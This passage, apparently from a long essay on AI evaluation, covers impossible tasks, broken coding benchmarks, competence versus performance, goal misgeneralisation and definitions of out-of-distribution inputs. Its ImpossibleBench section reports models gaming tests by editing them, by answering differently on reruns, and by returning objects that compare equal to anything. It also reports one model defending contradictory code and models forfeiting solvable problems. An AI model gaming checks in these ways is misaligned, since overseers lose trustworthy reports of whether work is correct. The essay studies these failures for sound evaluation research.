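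A task can also be possible and still almost never succeed. If a solver gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish five disks in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8%, and ten disks in about 0.003%. The solver is equally accurate on each move at every size, even though a graph of these results looks like a sudden loss of ability. These attempts still count as task failures, because a more reliable solver would have succeeded.

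A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all the results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made an error before move 50 with twelve. Accuracy also hardly changed when the researchers gave models the procedure for solving the puzzle, so that they only had to carry it out.

Lawsen's test, in which models wrote a short program that prints the solution, doesn't overturn this. The Apple researchers compare using such tools to using software on a mathematics exam that requires integration by hand. The software could supply the answer, but the teacher wants to know whether the student can do the work. Writing the program and carrying out the moves are different tasks. Both were possible at eight disks, so failing to carry out the moves still counts as a failure even if the model can write the program.

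Newer models still failed on larger puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell steeply as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%.

The paper's interpretation is less convincing. It locates the "collapse" at the size where accuracy falls fastest, but any falling curve has such a point. It also argues that genuine reasoning should decline gradually and pattern matching abruptly. But its own formula for the Tower of Hanoi multiplies the chances of getting each move right, so it gives an abrupt decline for any solver with a small, steady error rate. The results are evidence that models from 2025 could not reliably carry out long solutions, but they don't show why. Newer models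 have since replaced all six.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

Mathematics can settle whether a puzzle is solvable, but for problems taken from real software, somebody usually has to read the problem and its tests. OpenAI's engineers did this for 138 problems in the company's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced details that a correct repair didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. A further 5.1% had other faults.

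The problem whose tests import a function by name is of the first kind. The description never mentions the name, `get_annotation`, and would have been word for word the same if the tests had required a different one. A programmer who has only the description cannot tell which name the tests require, and no sensible repair defines a function under every possible name. This is a practical example of Mahran's result. As with the parcel sorter, an occasional lucky guess doesn't make the test fair.

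A problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, is an example of the second kind. The original programmers fixed three reported faults in one change. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

These flaws had survived a review intended to remove them. To create the Verified set in 2024, OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI later recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's problems are broken. In one review, AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public problems broken, and in another, software engineers found 249. A separate audit of the whole set, reported in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench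 Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% unsolvable.

"Broken" is a wider category than "impossible" because it includes problems whose tests are weak enough for an incomplete repair to pass. The best models passed 80.3% of the public set, but the engineers judged only about 66% of it sound, so at least 14% of the problems were both broken and passed. Weak tests and lucky guesses probably account for some of those passes, and memory of the published repairs may account for others. A model that remembers a repair can solve the problem, but that is little evidence of its programming ability.

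### Impossible tasks on purpose

Testers can also use impossible tasks to detect cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes problems from two programming benchmarks and alters the tests so that no correct program can pass them. A model that passes these tests has cheated, which is much harder to establish on an ordinary benchmark.

The researchers altered the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, they changed a single expected value. For example, a function that counts numbers of a certain kind has to return 3 when the correct count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicts it, so the same calculation has to give both 4 and 5. They made both versions of 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, which mostly involve writing one function, and of 349 from SWE-bench Verified, which involve larger projects. A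 language model wrote the alterations. For the SWE-bench problems, the researchers then confirmed that the altered tests rejected both the original repair and the unrepaired program.

The models could read and edit the tests, and had several chances to submit. In the main experiments their instructions were strict: follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. On the one-off SWE-bench problems, *ImpossibleBench* reports these cheating rates:

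| Model | Share of impossible problems passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote a function that counted how often it had run and returned a different answer the second time, or an object that evaluated as equal to whatever the test compared it with.

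No solution could satisfy both the description and the tests, but it is still fair to blame a model for cheating, because it could always have followed the description and reported the conflict. The cheating was therefore a real task failure, like a car's failure to stop safely after leaving its operating range.

However, "cheating" may be too strong a word for some of the passes. In one case, the code contradicted the description, and Claude Opus 4.1 defended it as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

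The rates also depended heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's rate was 92% with looser instructions and 1% with the strictest. The loosest version told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. These instructions contradicted each other, so a pass under them is weak evidence of dishonesty. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when they weren't told to pass the tests, so the contradiction can't be the main cause.

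Whether models could give up also affected how often they cheated. In the standard set-up, a model that failed the tests had to keep trying. When the researchers let models end the attempt by asking for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench problems fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. How much credit a model should get for asking is a separate scoring question, but a test without this option will exaggerate how often a model cheats when it can ask for a human.

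*CS2881r week 8*, a write-up of a smaller experiment, also found that models differed. GPT-5-mini cheated consistently once a task became impossible, while Llama-4-maverick rarely did. All these models date from 2025, so the rates don't describe current ones.

Mixing a few impossible problems into an ordinary test would give a benchmark designer only a rough estimate of how many passes on the other problems are dishonest. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy problems than on impossible versions of hard ones, but models have the least need to cheat on the original easy problems.

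## Checking that the system attempted the task

Once a tester knows that a task was possible, the next check is whether the system attempted it. A student who leaves an exam question blank gets the same mark as one who answers it wrongly, but a blank is much weaker evidence that the student couldn't have answered. Attempts are hard to identify in machines because most machines produce some output whatever happens, and output that had nothing to do with the task can look just like a poor attempt at it.

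### Competence and performance

*Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) addressed a related problem in linguistics by distinguishing competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of it. Natural speech contains many false starts, broken rules and sentences that change course halfway. Speakers can know their grammar and still make these errors, because memory limits, distraction and slips also affect what they say. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker without these limits.

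An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has probably just slipped, while one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives both examples and argues that anyone comparing humans with machines should separate these two kinds of failure, as psychologists already do with infants and animals. Babies apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, even though they drop their toys. In experiments, they stare for longer at an object that seems to float without support than at one resting on a surface. They drop toys because they can't yet control their hands well.

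Testing a system in a way that avoids a known limitation can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it harder to attribute chimpanzees' failure to learn English to their vocal tract alone.

When comparing machines with humans, Firestone recommends giving the machines human limits, giving humans the machines' limits, or fitting the task to each. Zhou and Firestone tried the second approach. Image classifiers confidently label some meaningless-looking patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", but they must choose from a fixed list, so they cannot answer "grey bars on a swirling background". When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the classifiers more often than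 chance. Some of these odd labels are probably sensible answers to "which of these fits best?" rather than failed attempts to say what the picture shows.

Other differences remain after such allowances. Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone takes this to be a real difference from human vision, because a restricted list of labels can't explain it.

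### Three sources of underperformance in language models

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence so that it doesn't depend on whether a program knows anything. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily question a language model's good results but seldom ask whether a model that did badly has the ability anyway. They identify three factors that can make a model do badly at something it has the ability to do.

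Auxiliary demands are requirements of a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a tester could check a model's sensitivity to grammar by asking which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and having it reply 1 or 2. The tester could instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. The question requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which a system can be unable to make even if it follows the rules.

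A model that has to answer at once can do only a limited amount of processing. One experimental model can repeat its internal calculation as many times as the tester allows. It had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it switched to "glow sticks".

Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside a network disrupts another. Nanda and colleagues studied networks that learned clock-face addition, where 9 + 5 = 2. They found that a network could contain a general method for such sums while memorised answers still interfered with it. The network did well on new sums only after further training removed the memorised answers.

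Explanations like these can be stretched to excuse almost any failure. For example, models did well on letter-pattern puzzles but worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly. That reply is easy to test by giving a model a tool that counts. If the model still fails the scrambled puzzles, counting probably wasn't the obstacle.

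In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) suggest the reasonable rule that a failure counts against an ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with having the ability. They apply it to the well-known trouble language models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. The task is still possible, because each token has a fixed spelling that a model could learn. A wrong count is therefore a failure, but it is better evidence about the model's ability to spell than about its ability to count.

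*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a single wrong answer can also result from ambiguous wording, random variation in the output or errors in extracting the answer, and recommends looking for a stable pattern across similar questions before diagnosing a weakness.

None of this means the system did not attempt the task. The person who said "swimmed" was certainly trying to speak English, and a model with too little time for a sum may still be doing addition. We need a different test to decide whether the system made an attempt.

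### What is 23 + 34?

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from an old analysis of human abilities, on which a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. To apply this to models, they replace trying with producing output that is best explained as directed at the task. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, such output reliably succeeds across many instances.

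The account requires only some set of conditions because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. It requires reliability because even a program that picks tokens at random will occasionally produce a right answer. The "if" clause excludes success by coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who picks out the vases in the worst condition. He seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries because the vases in the worst condition in this batch happen to be the forgeries.

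To decide what an output was directed at, they propose a behavioural test with two conditions. The output should change when the tester changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and it should stay the same when the tester changes it in a way that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" It might be adding, but it would also answer 57 if the prompt had told it to output 57 whatever it was asked, and it might do so by luck if the prompt had asked for a random number between 50 and 60. The test separates the three:

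| Prompt | Output if 23 becomes 24 | Output if "+" becomes "plus" |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 58 | 57 |
| An order to output 57, then the question | 57 | 57 |
| An order to output a random number from 50 to 60, then the question | Probably not 57 | Probably not 57 |

In the second row the output doesn't respond to a relevant change, and in the third it responds to an irrelevant one. One trial may not expose the random answers, because a model that picks uniformly at random among the eleven whole numbers will repeat 57 one time in eleven. Three rewordings would all give 57 only one time in 1,331.

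A system can attempt a task and still fail at it. If a model answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34 no matter how the tester words the questions, it is probably adding badly.

The two conditions are not quite enough as they stand. A model that multiplies would answer 782 to the original question, 816 when 23 becomes 24, and 782 again when the tester rewords it, so it would pass as attempting addition. Harding and Sharadin recognise that ruling out a rival explanation requires a change on which the two explanations disagree. Here the tester could ask for 22 + 35. The sum is still 57 but the product falls to 770. (This also shows that a change "matters" only if it alters the right answer, since 22 + 35 is a different question with the same one.)

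Their protocol for evaluating a model has five steps:

1. Decide what will count as doing the task, and generate many instances of it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Give the model every instance and record its outputs.
4. Test whether each output was an attempt, using a test fixed in advance, and discard those that were not.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, in at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the instances it attempted. Otherwise conclude that it lacks the ability.

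The protocol also allows fairer comparisons between models. Each model can have the prompt that suits it best, because step 4 discards any success that came from a prompt containing the answer.

Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to explain why different kinds of prompt help. Giving the model a few solved examples before a question mainly gets it to attempt the right task, while asking it to write out its reasoning mainly makes an attempt more likely to succeed. So if a model fails only without examples, it may not have been attempting the task.

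### Where the behavioural test falls short

We can't always tell from behaviour what a system is attempting, because two activities that give the same outputs in all conditions will pass all the same behavioural tests. Harding and Sharadin give the example of understanding language and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. They reply that the behavioural test is only one way to apply their definition. Finding the best explanation may require looking inside the model and intervening on how it represents its input. That seems right, but the verdict then depends on methods much harder to use than changing a number in a prompt.

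For practical purposes, a tester doesn't need to rule out every rival explanation. Harding and Sharadin limit the changes to those that could occur when the model is used. If Kevin works for an auctioneer who handles only vases Kevin has memorised, he can spot forgeries in that job without having a general ability to do so. The operating range therefore determines which changes are worth trying.

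Some tasks have no irrelevant changes for a tester to make. In translation, for example, almost any change to a sentence can change the correct translation. Harding and Sharadin accept this limitation and call their test coarse-grained. A tester could still reword the instruction from "translate into French" to "put into French", but a stable output would show only that the instruction's wording made no difference. It is also unclear how much a tester has to reword a familiar question before the system can no longer rely on a memorised answer.

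A model that attempts few instances gives little evidence either way. Suppose it responds to 200 sums with 198 jokes and two correct answers. Discarding the jokes leaves a perfect record, but a model that adds correctly only half the time would get both right in one case out of four, and the two it attempted may have been the easiest. Harding and Sharadin respond that the evidence grows with the number of attempts, and that claims about ability need caution where attempts are rare. They suggest that testers might then look at the model's internal states as well as its answers. (Discarding outputs also changes the score, which raises questions of its own.)

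The hardest case for the account is a model that never attempts a task. Developers often train language models on people's preferences between outputs, partly to stop them producing things like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly reduces attempts and leaves the ability in place, since a suitable prompt or a little more training can bring the behaviour back. If the training worked perfectly, the model might still be one that would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin offer an amendment, borrowed from work on human abilities, which requires that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. They also doubt whether "if it tried" has a definite meaning for a model like this.

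### A coin in the wrong place

So far the wrong outputs have come from confusion, bad luck or an odd prompt, but a system can also skilfully pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward. A program generated the levels, so they varied widely, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

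Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Their conference slides illustrate capability failure with an agent whose view of the game is corrupted by changes in contrast.

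Counting coins would have been a poor way to tell what the agent was attempting. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. It often reached the coin on its way to the right, and when it missed the coin, it ran straight past.

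An agent heading for the end wall would have behaved identically in training, so "move right" was not the only explanation. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. Like asking for 22 + 35, this tests a case in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. Harding and Sharadin leave open how to test for attempts in systems trained by reinforcement learning, and the permeable wall seems a good model for such tests.

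Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let τ be the path an agent takes. One probability, p_agt(τ), averages over possible goals R, and the other, p_dev(τ), averages over fixed rules of behaviour d that have no goal:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over d

Here η is the probability assigned to each goal or rule beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward is low but p_agt(τ) is greater on average than p_dev(τ), so a goal explains the path better than a rule does. In a small grid maze, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to an agent that went to where the goal used to be, and about 7% to one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems.

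If the task was to get the coin, the agent mostly didn't attempt it, so its misses are weak evidence about whether it could reach a coin in the middle of a level. The developers still have a defect to fix, but more practice at jumping over lava won't fix it. Training on levels where the coin isn't always at the end does help. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that training with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the agent seek them anywhere.

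Sometimes training doesn't determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards didn't distinguish shape from colour, so this is a mistake only if the trainers cared about the shape and not the colour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and applies it to honesty. If an evaluator's judgements are always correct during training, an agent that learns to answer honestly earns the same reward as one that learns to simulate the evaluator. The two agents may behave differently when the evaluator makes a mistake.

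Ordinary training maximises average reward, so levels that separate the coin from the wall have little effect if they are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the worst-case expected regret instead, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. A rare type of level then still matters if the agent does badly on it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case expected regret. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find the ideal solution.

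More recent work suggests that agents often have consistent preferences even in situations where training gave them no goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, in 276 combinations, and recorded which it reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs that weren't used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. An agent in an unfamiliar maze was therefore usually attempting something, even when nobody had defined a correct choice.

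### Forfeits and near misses

Most benchmarks record a wrong answer without recording whether it was an attempt. Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, add that information. Their benchmark has 285 problems about shapes and space, and a program or simulator checks the answers. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, models that newer ones have since replaced. For every result that scored below 0.6, another language model read the problem, the answer, the checker's report and any visible reasoning, and chose one of five labels:

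- Evasion/Forfeit, if the model declined or returned an empty or placeholder answer
- Trivialized/Misframed, if it solved a different or easier problem
- Runaway Overthinking, if it reasoned at length without producing a usable answer
- Local-Only, if the parts made sense but didn't fit together
- Near-Miss, if the answer was mostly right and failed a single check

GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored 57.6% without tools, but they failed in different ways. Evasion/Forfeit accounted for 68% of GPT-5.2's failures, while Gemini's were mostly Local-Only. If the labels are right, most of GPT-5.2's failures are weak evidence about how well it does geometry. With tools such as a Python interpreter, the share of GPT-5.2's failures that were forfeits fell to 44%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's share tripled.

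In one forfeit, the model had to produce a Delaunay triangulation, which joins a set of points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. The model described the problem as computationally infeasible and returned no triangles. Unlike the River Crossing puzzles with six pairs, this problem had a solution. Giving up on a solvable problem is a bad result for a user, but it is a different weakness from drawing the wrong triangles.

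The labels are less certain than the scores. The judge was a version of GPT-5.2, one of the models under test, and it couldn't see Gemini's reasoning. It also had to choose exactly one label, although it gave a confidence score to flag doubtful cases. Under the instructions for the triangulation problem, an answer counts as a forfeit if the checking program can't read a list of triangles in it. A model could work out every triangle, format the list wrongly, and get the same label as one that returned nothing. Someone would have to read the original answer to find out which had happened.

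## Deciding whether an input is out of distribution

When a system attempts a feasible task and gets it wrong, the next step is to check whether the input was out of distribution. If it was, the error may only reflect a gap in the training data. Otherwise, the error is evidence of a flaw in what the system learned. Researchers have several ways of comparing an input with the training data, and these can give opposite answers about the same input.

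### What changed?

Let X stand for an input, such as a photograph, and Y for the correct answer, such as "cat". The training data come from a distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each input together with its answer. The inputs that the system meets later come from a distribution Q(X, Y). If Q differs from P, a shift has occurred. There are four common kinds:

- In a covariate shift, the inputs change, but P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. The brightened cats are an example.
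- In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. For example, a light switch in the down position usually means "on" in Britain and "off" in the United States.
- In a label shift, some answers become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. An illness may be common in a hospital and rare in the general population.
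- In a semantic shift, answers appear that had zero probability in training, such as "aeroplane" for the cat-or-dog classifier.

The definition of semantic shift follows *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026). The rest of these definitions follow Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

A label shift can make previously good answers wrong even when every input is familiar. Suppose a certain shadow shows on the scans of 90% of people with an illness and 10% of people without it. In a hospital where half the patients have the illness, nine out of ten people with the shadow are ill, but in a screening programme where one person in a hundred has the illness, only about one in twelve people with the shadow is ill. A model trained at the hospital might label everyone with the shadow in the screening programme as ill, even though every scan looks like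 one from its training data. The shift is a property of the whole collection of scans, so nobody could detect it from a single scan.

A covariate shift, by contrast, can expose a rule that was already wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) gives the example of an image model that had learned to rely on backgrounds such as grass, and so failed to recognise cows on a beach even though the correct label was still "cow".

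Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that generalising is impossible if the new distribution bears no resemblance to the old one. Before blaming a model for a poor result, evaluators may therefore want to ask how well any model of its kind could have done.

### British and American light switches

A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao presents with the idea of its proof, helps to answer this for yes-or-no classification. Call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. Let ε_S(h) be the share of source inputs that a model h gets wrong, and ε_T(h) the share of target inputs. Then for every model h in a given class of models,

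ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

The divergence d compares the two sets of inputs without using the answers. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of models. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, ε_S(h) + ε_T(h), that any single model h in the class achieves.

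The proof takes three steps. Let h* be that best model.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d more than their rate of disagreement on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

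Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is λ.

Suppose a model must judge from the position of a switch whether a light is on, and it trains in Britain but is used in the United States. If half the switches are up in both countries, the inputs have the same distribution and d is zero. But the rule "down means on" is always right in Britain and always wrong in the United States, and the reverse is true of "up means on". A model that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time in each country. Every rule's error rates in the two countries add up to 100%, so λ is 1.

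A large λ also sets a minimum for the target error. A model's source and target error rates always add up to at least λ, so if λ is 0.5, a model with a source error of 5% has a target error of at least 45%. We can then infer little about that particular model from its poor transfer, because any model of the same kind that did well on the source would also have done badly on the target.

λ depends on the kind of model. If the model can also see the nearest wall socket, it could use one rule beside British sockets and the other beside American ones, so λ falls to zero. The bound is no better, however, because ½d rises to 1: two models can agree beside every British socket and disagree beside every American one. Training in Britain gives no reason to prefer either of them.

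Zhao proves a general version of this last point. If some target inputs never occur in the source, two possible targets can fit the source equally well but require opposite answers on those inputs. A method that learns only from the source produces the same model in both cases, so it cannot guarantee a good result in both. This is similar to Mahran's proof about the parcel sorter, except that here it is the training data that look the same in two situations.

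Some training methods try to reduce the divergence by making a model discard whatever distinguishes the source from the target. Zhao warns that this can increase λ. In this example, the model would ignore the sockets, which would return λ to 1.

Calculating λ requires correct answers for the target. A tester who has some can train the same kind of model on source and target data together. If that model does well on both, λ is small, and the original failure came from the training rather than the kind of model. If it does badly, the tester learns less, because a better model of the same kind may exist. The bound is only an upper limit on target error, so a model can do well on the target even when the right-hand side is large.

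### A rubber band around the training data

The obvious way to decide whether a particular input is outside the training data is geometric. Each input becomes a point, with one coordinate for each number that describes it. The convex hull of the training points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. By this definition, a model interpolates when its input is inside the hull and extrapolates when its input is outside.

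Testing whether an input falls inside the convex hull of the training data works well in two dimensions but badly in thousands. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue from theory and experiments that in more than 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull.

The more coordinates the data have, the more likely a new point from the same distribution is to fall outside the convex hull of the training points. To be inside the hull, the new point must at least lie between the smallest and largest training values on every coordinate. With 1,000 training points, the chance of this on one coordinate is 999/1,001, or 99.8%, because the new value is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. If these were independent, the chance of being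 within the range on all of them would be about 0.2%, and a point that was could still be outside the hull. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so 0.2% is not a reliable estimate for them.

When there are more coordinates than training points, the convex hull of those points is flat, like a triangle of paper in a room, so a new point will almost never lie in it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull "ultimately useless" in that case.

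So nearly every new photograph is outside the hull, including photographs from the training distribution and ones the model labels correctly. However, pixels may be the wrong coordinates to use. A neural network turns its input into a series of internal representations, each a list of numbers, and bases its answer on the last of them. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that most test points do lie inside the hull of the training points in this last representation. Even there, accuracy was more closely related to measures of how close a point was to the training data than to whether it was inside the hull.

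### Has the model seen blue squares?

Suppose a model has trained on red circles, red squares and blue circles, and then meets a blue square. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, poses this puzzle in terms of abstract features, and asks whether the new combination should count as out of distribution even if the model handles it well. The answer depends on the definition:

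- By data source, the blue square is out of distribution, because the training data included none. This is easy to check and doesn't depend on the model, but what people regard as a new category may differ very little from the old ones.
- By distance in representation, it depends on where the model places the blue square relative to the shapes it trained on. This fits the model better, but somebody has to choose the representation, the measure of distance and the cut-off.
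- By the model's success, the blue square is in distribution if the model gets it right.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, define "out of distribution" by whether the model succeeds. They sampled 256 answers to each mathematics problem from small language models, and counted a problem as out of distribution for a model if none of its 256 answers was correct. They reasonably wanted to separate problems that a model solves occasionally from those it practically never solves. But their definition makes "the model fails out of distribution" true by definition, so that statement can't explain any failure. Defining the operating range as wherever the system works is circular in the same way.

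Under this definition, a problem can also change category when neither it nor the training data has changed. A problem that a model solves on average twice in 256 attempts has about a 13% chance of producing no correct answer in a fresh set of 256, and would then count as out of distribution. When Kim and colleagues gave one model further training on mathematics, 16.7% of the test problems it had solved one to four times had no correct answers afterwards, though chance alone could account for much of that.

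The term "model scope" already covers the inputs that a model gets right. Anyone who uses "out of distribution" to explain errors needs a definition that doesn't depend on those errors, and should choose it before seeing the results.

### Crystals with a missing element

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) show in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* how much the definition of "out of distribution" can matter. They trained models mainly to predict a crystal's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements, using three databases with about 76,000, 146,000 and one million entries. In each of more than 700 tests, they removed one group of crystals from the training data, such as all those containing magnesium or with a certain symmetry, and tested the model on that group. The models ranged from collections of decision trees to a language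 model given descriptions of crystals.

All of these tests were out of distribution by data source, yet the models did well on most of them. The researchers scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. When they removed one element at a time from the middle-sized database, their best neural network scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, and a much simpler model built from decision trees did so in 68%. When they removed one type of symmetry instead, the network scored above 0.95 every time.

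To find out why, the researchers looked at where the test crystals fell among the training crystals in the models' representations. They projected each representation onto a plane, estimated how densely the training crystals covered each part of it, and counted a test crystal as inside the training domain if the density there was above a set threshold. These examples come from different databases and models:

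| Crystals removed from training | Share inside the training domain |
|---|---|
| Containing any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Containing five or more elements | 92% |
| Containing magnesium | 76% |
| Containing oxygen | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | 13% |

The table suggests that the model succeeded on crystals with five or more elements because most of them closely resembled crystals it had trained on. This is a simpler explanation than the one in earlier work, which had presented this success as an emergent ability of deep learning.

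The way a model represents elements probably matters too. Most of the models described an element by properties such as its row and column in the periodic table, so a missing element still resembled elements the model had seen. The language model received each element only as text. It did well on ordinary tests but had the worst results on most of the missing-element tests it was given.

The few hard tests mainly involved hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For these, more training data often made no difference or made predictions worse. When the researchers increased the training set for the hydrogen test from 10,000 crystals to a million, none containing hydrogen, the average error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold. The model increasingly overestimated their energies, apparently because it was learning the chemistry of other elements more precisely, which hydrogen compounds do not follow.

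The failure reflects what was missing from the training data, not the kind of model. When the same network was trained on a random sample of all the crystals, it scored at least 0.995 on the rest, so one model could handle hydrogen along with everything else. This is the equivalent of a small λ, although the bound strictly covers only yes-or-no classification.

Some of the failures would also matter less in practice than the scores suggest. Predictions for oxygen compounds were consistently too high, but their correlation with the true energies was still 0.9, so a chemist could use the predictions to rank those compounds.

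I think the study makes a strong case against treating every withheld category as a hard test. Its own boundary between inputs inside and outside the distribution is less secure, because the threshold was a choice, a two-dimensional projection loses information, and crystals in sparse regions did not always have large errors. In most of these examples, the representation also came from the trained model, which may place crystals apart partly because it handles them differently. The definition of "out of distribution" can then depend partly on how well the model performs. The test in the fifth row avoids this problem because it used descriptions that people had designed beforehand.

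### Typos and step-by-step reasoning

A materials scientist can list every crystal in a database, but an outsider usually can't tell whether a question is new to a language model. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of which their developers never disclose. One solution is to train a small model on known text.

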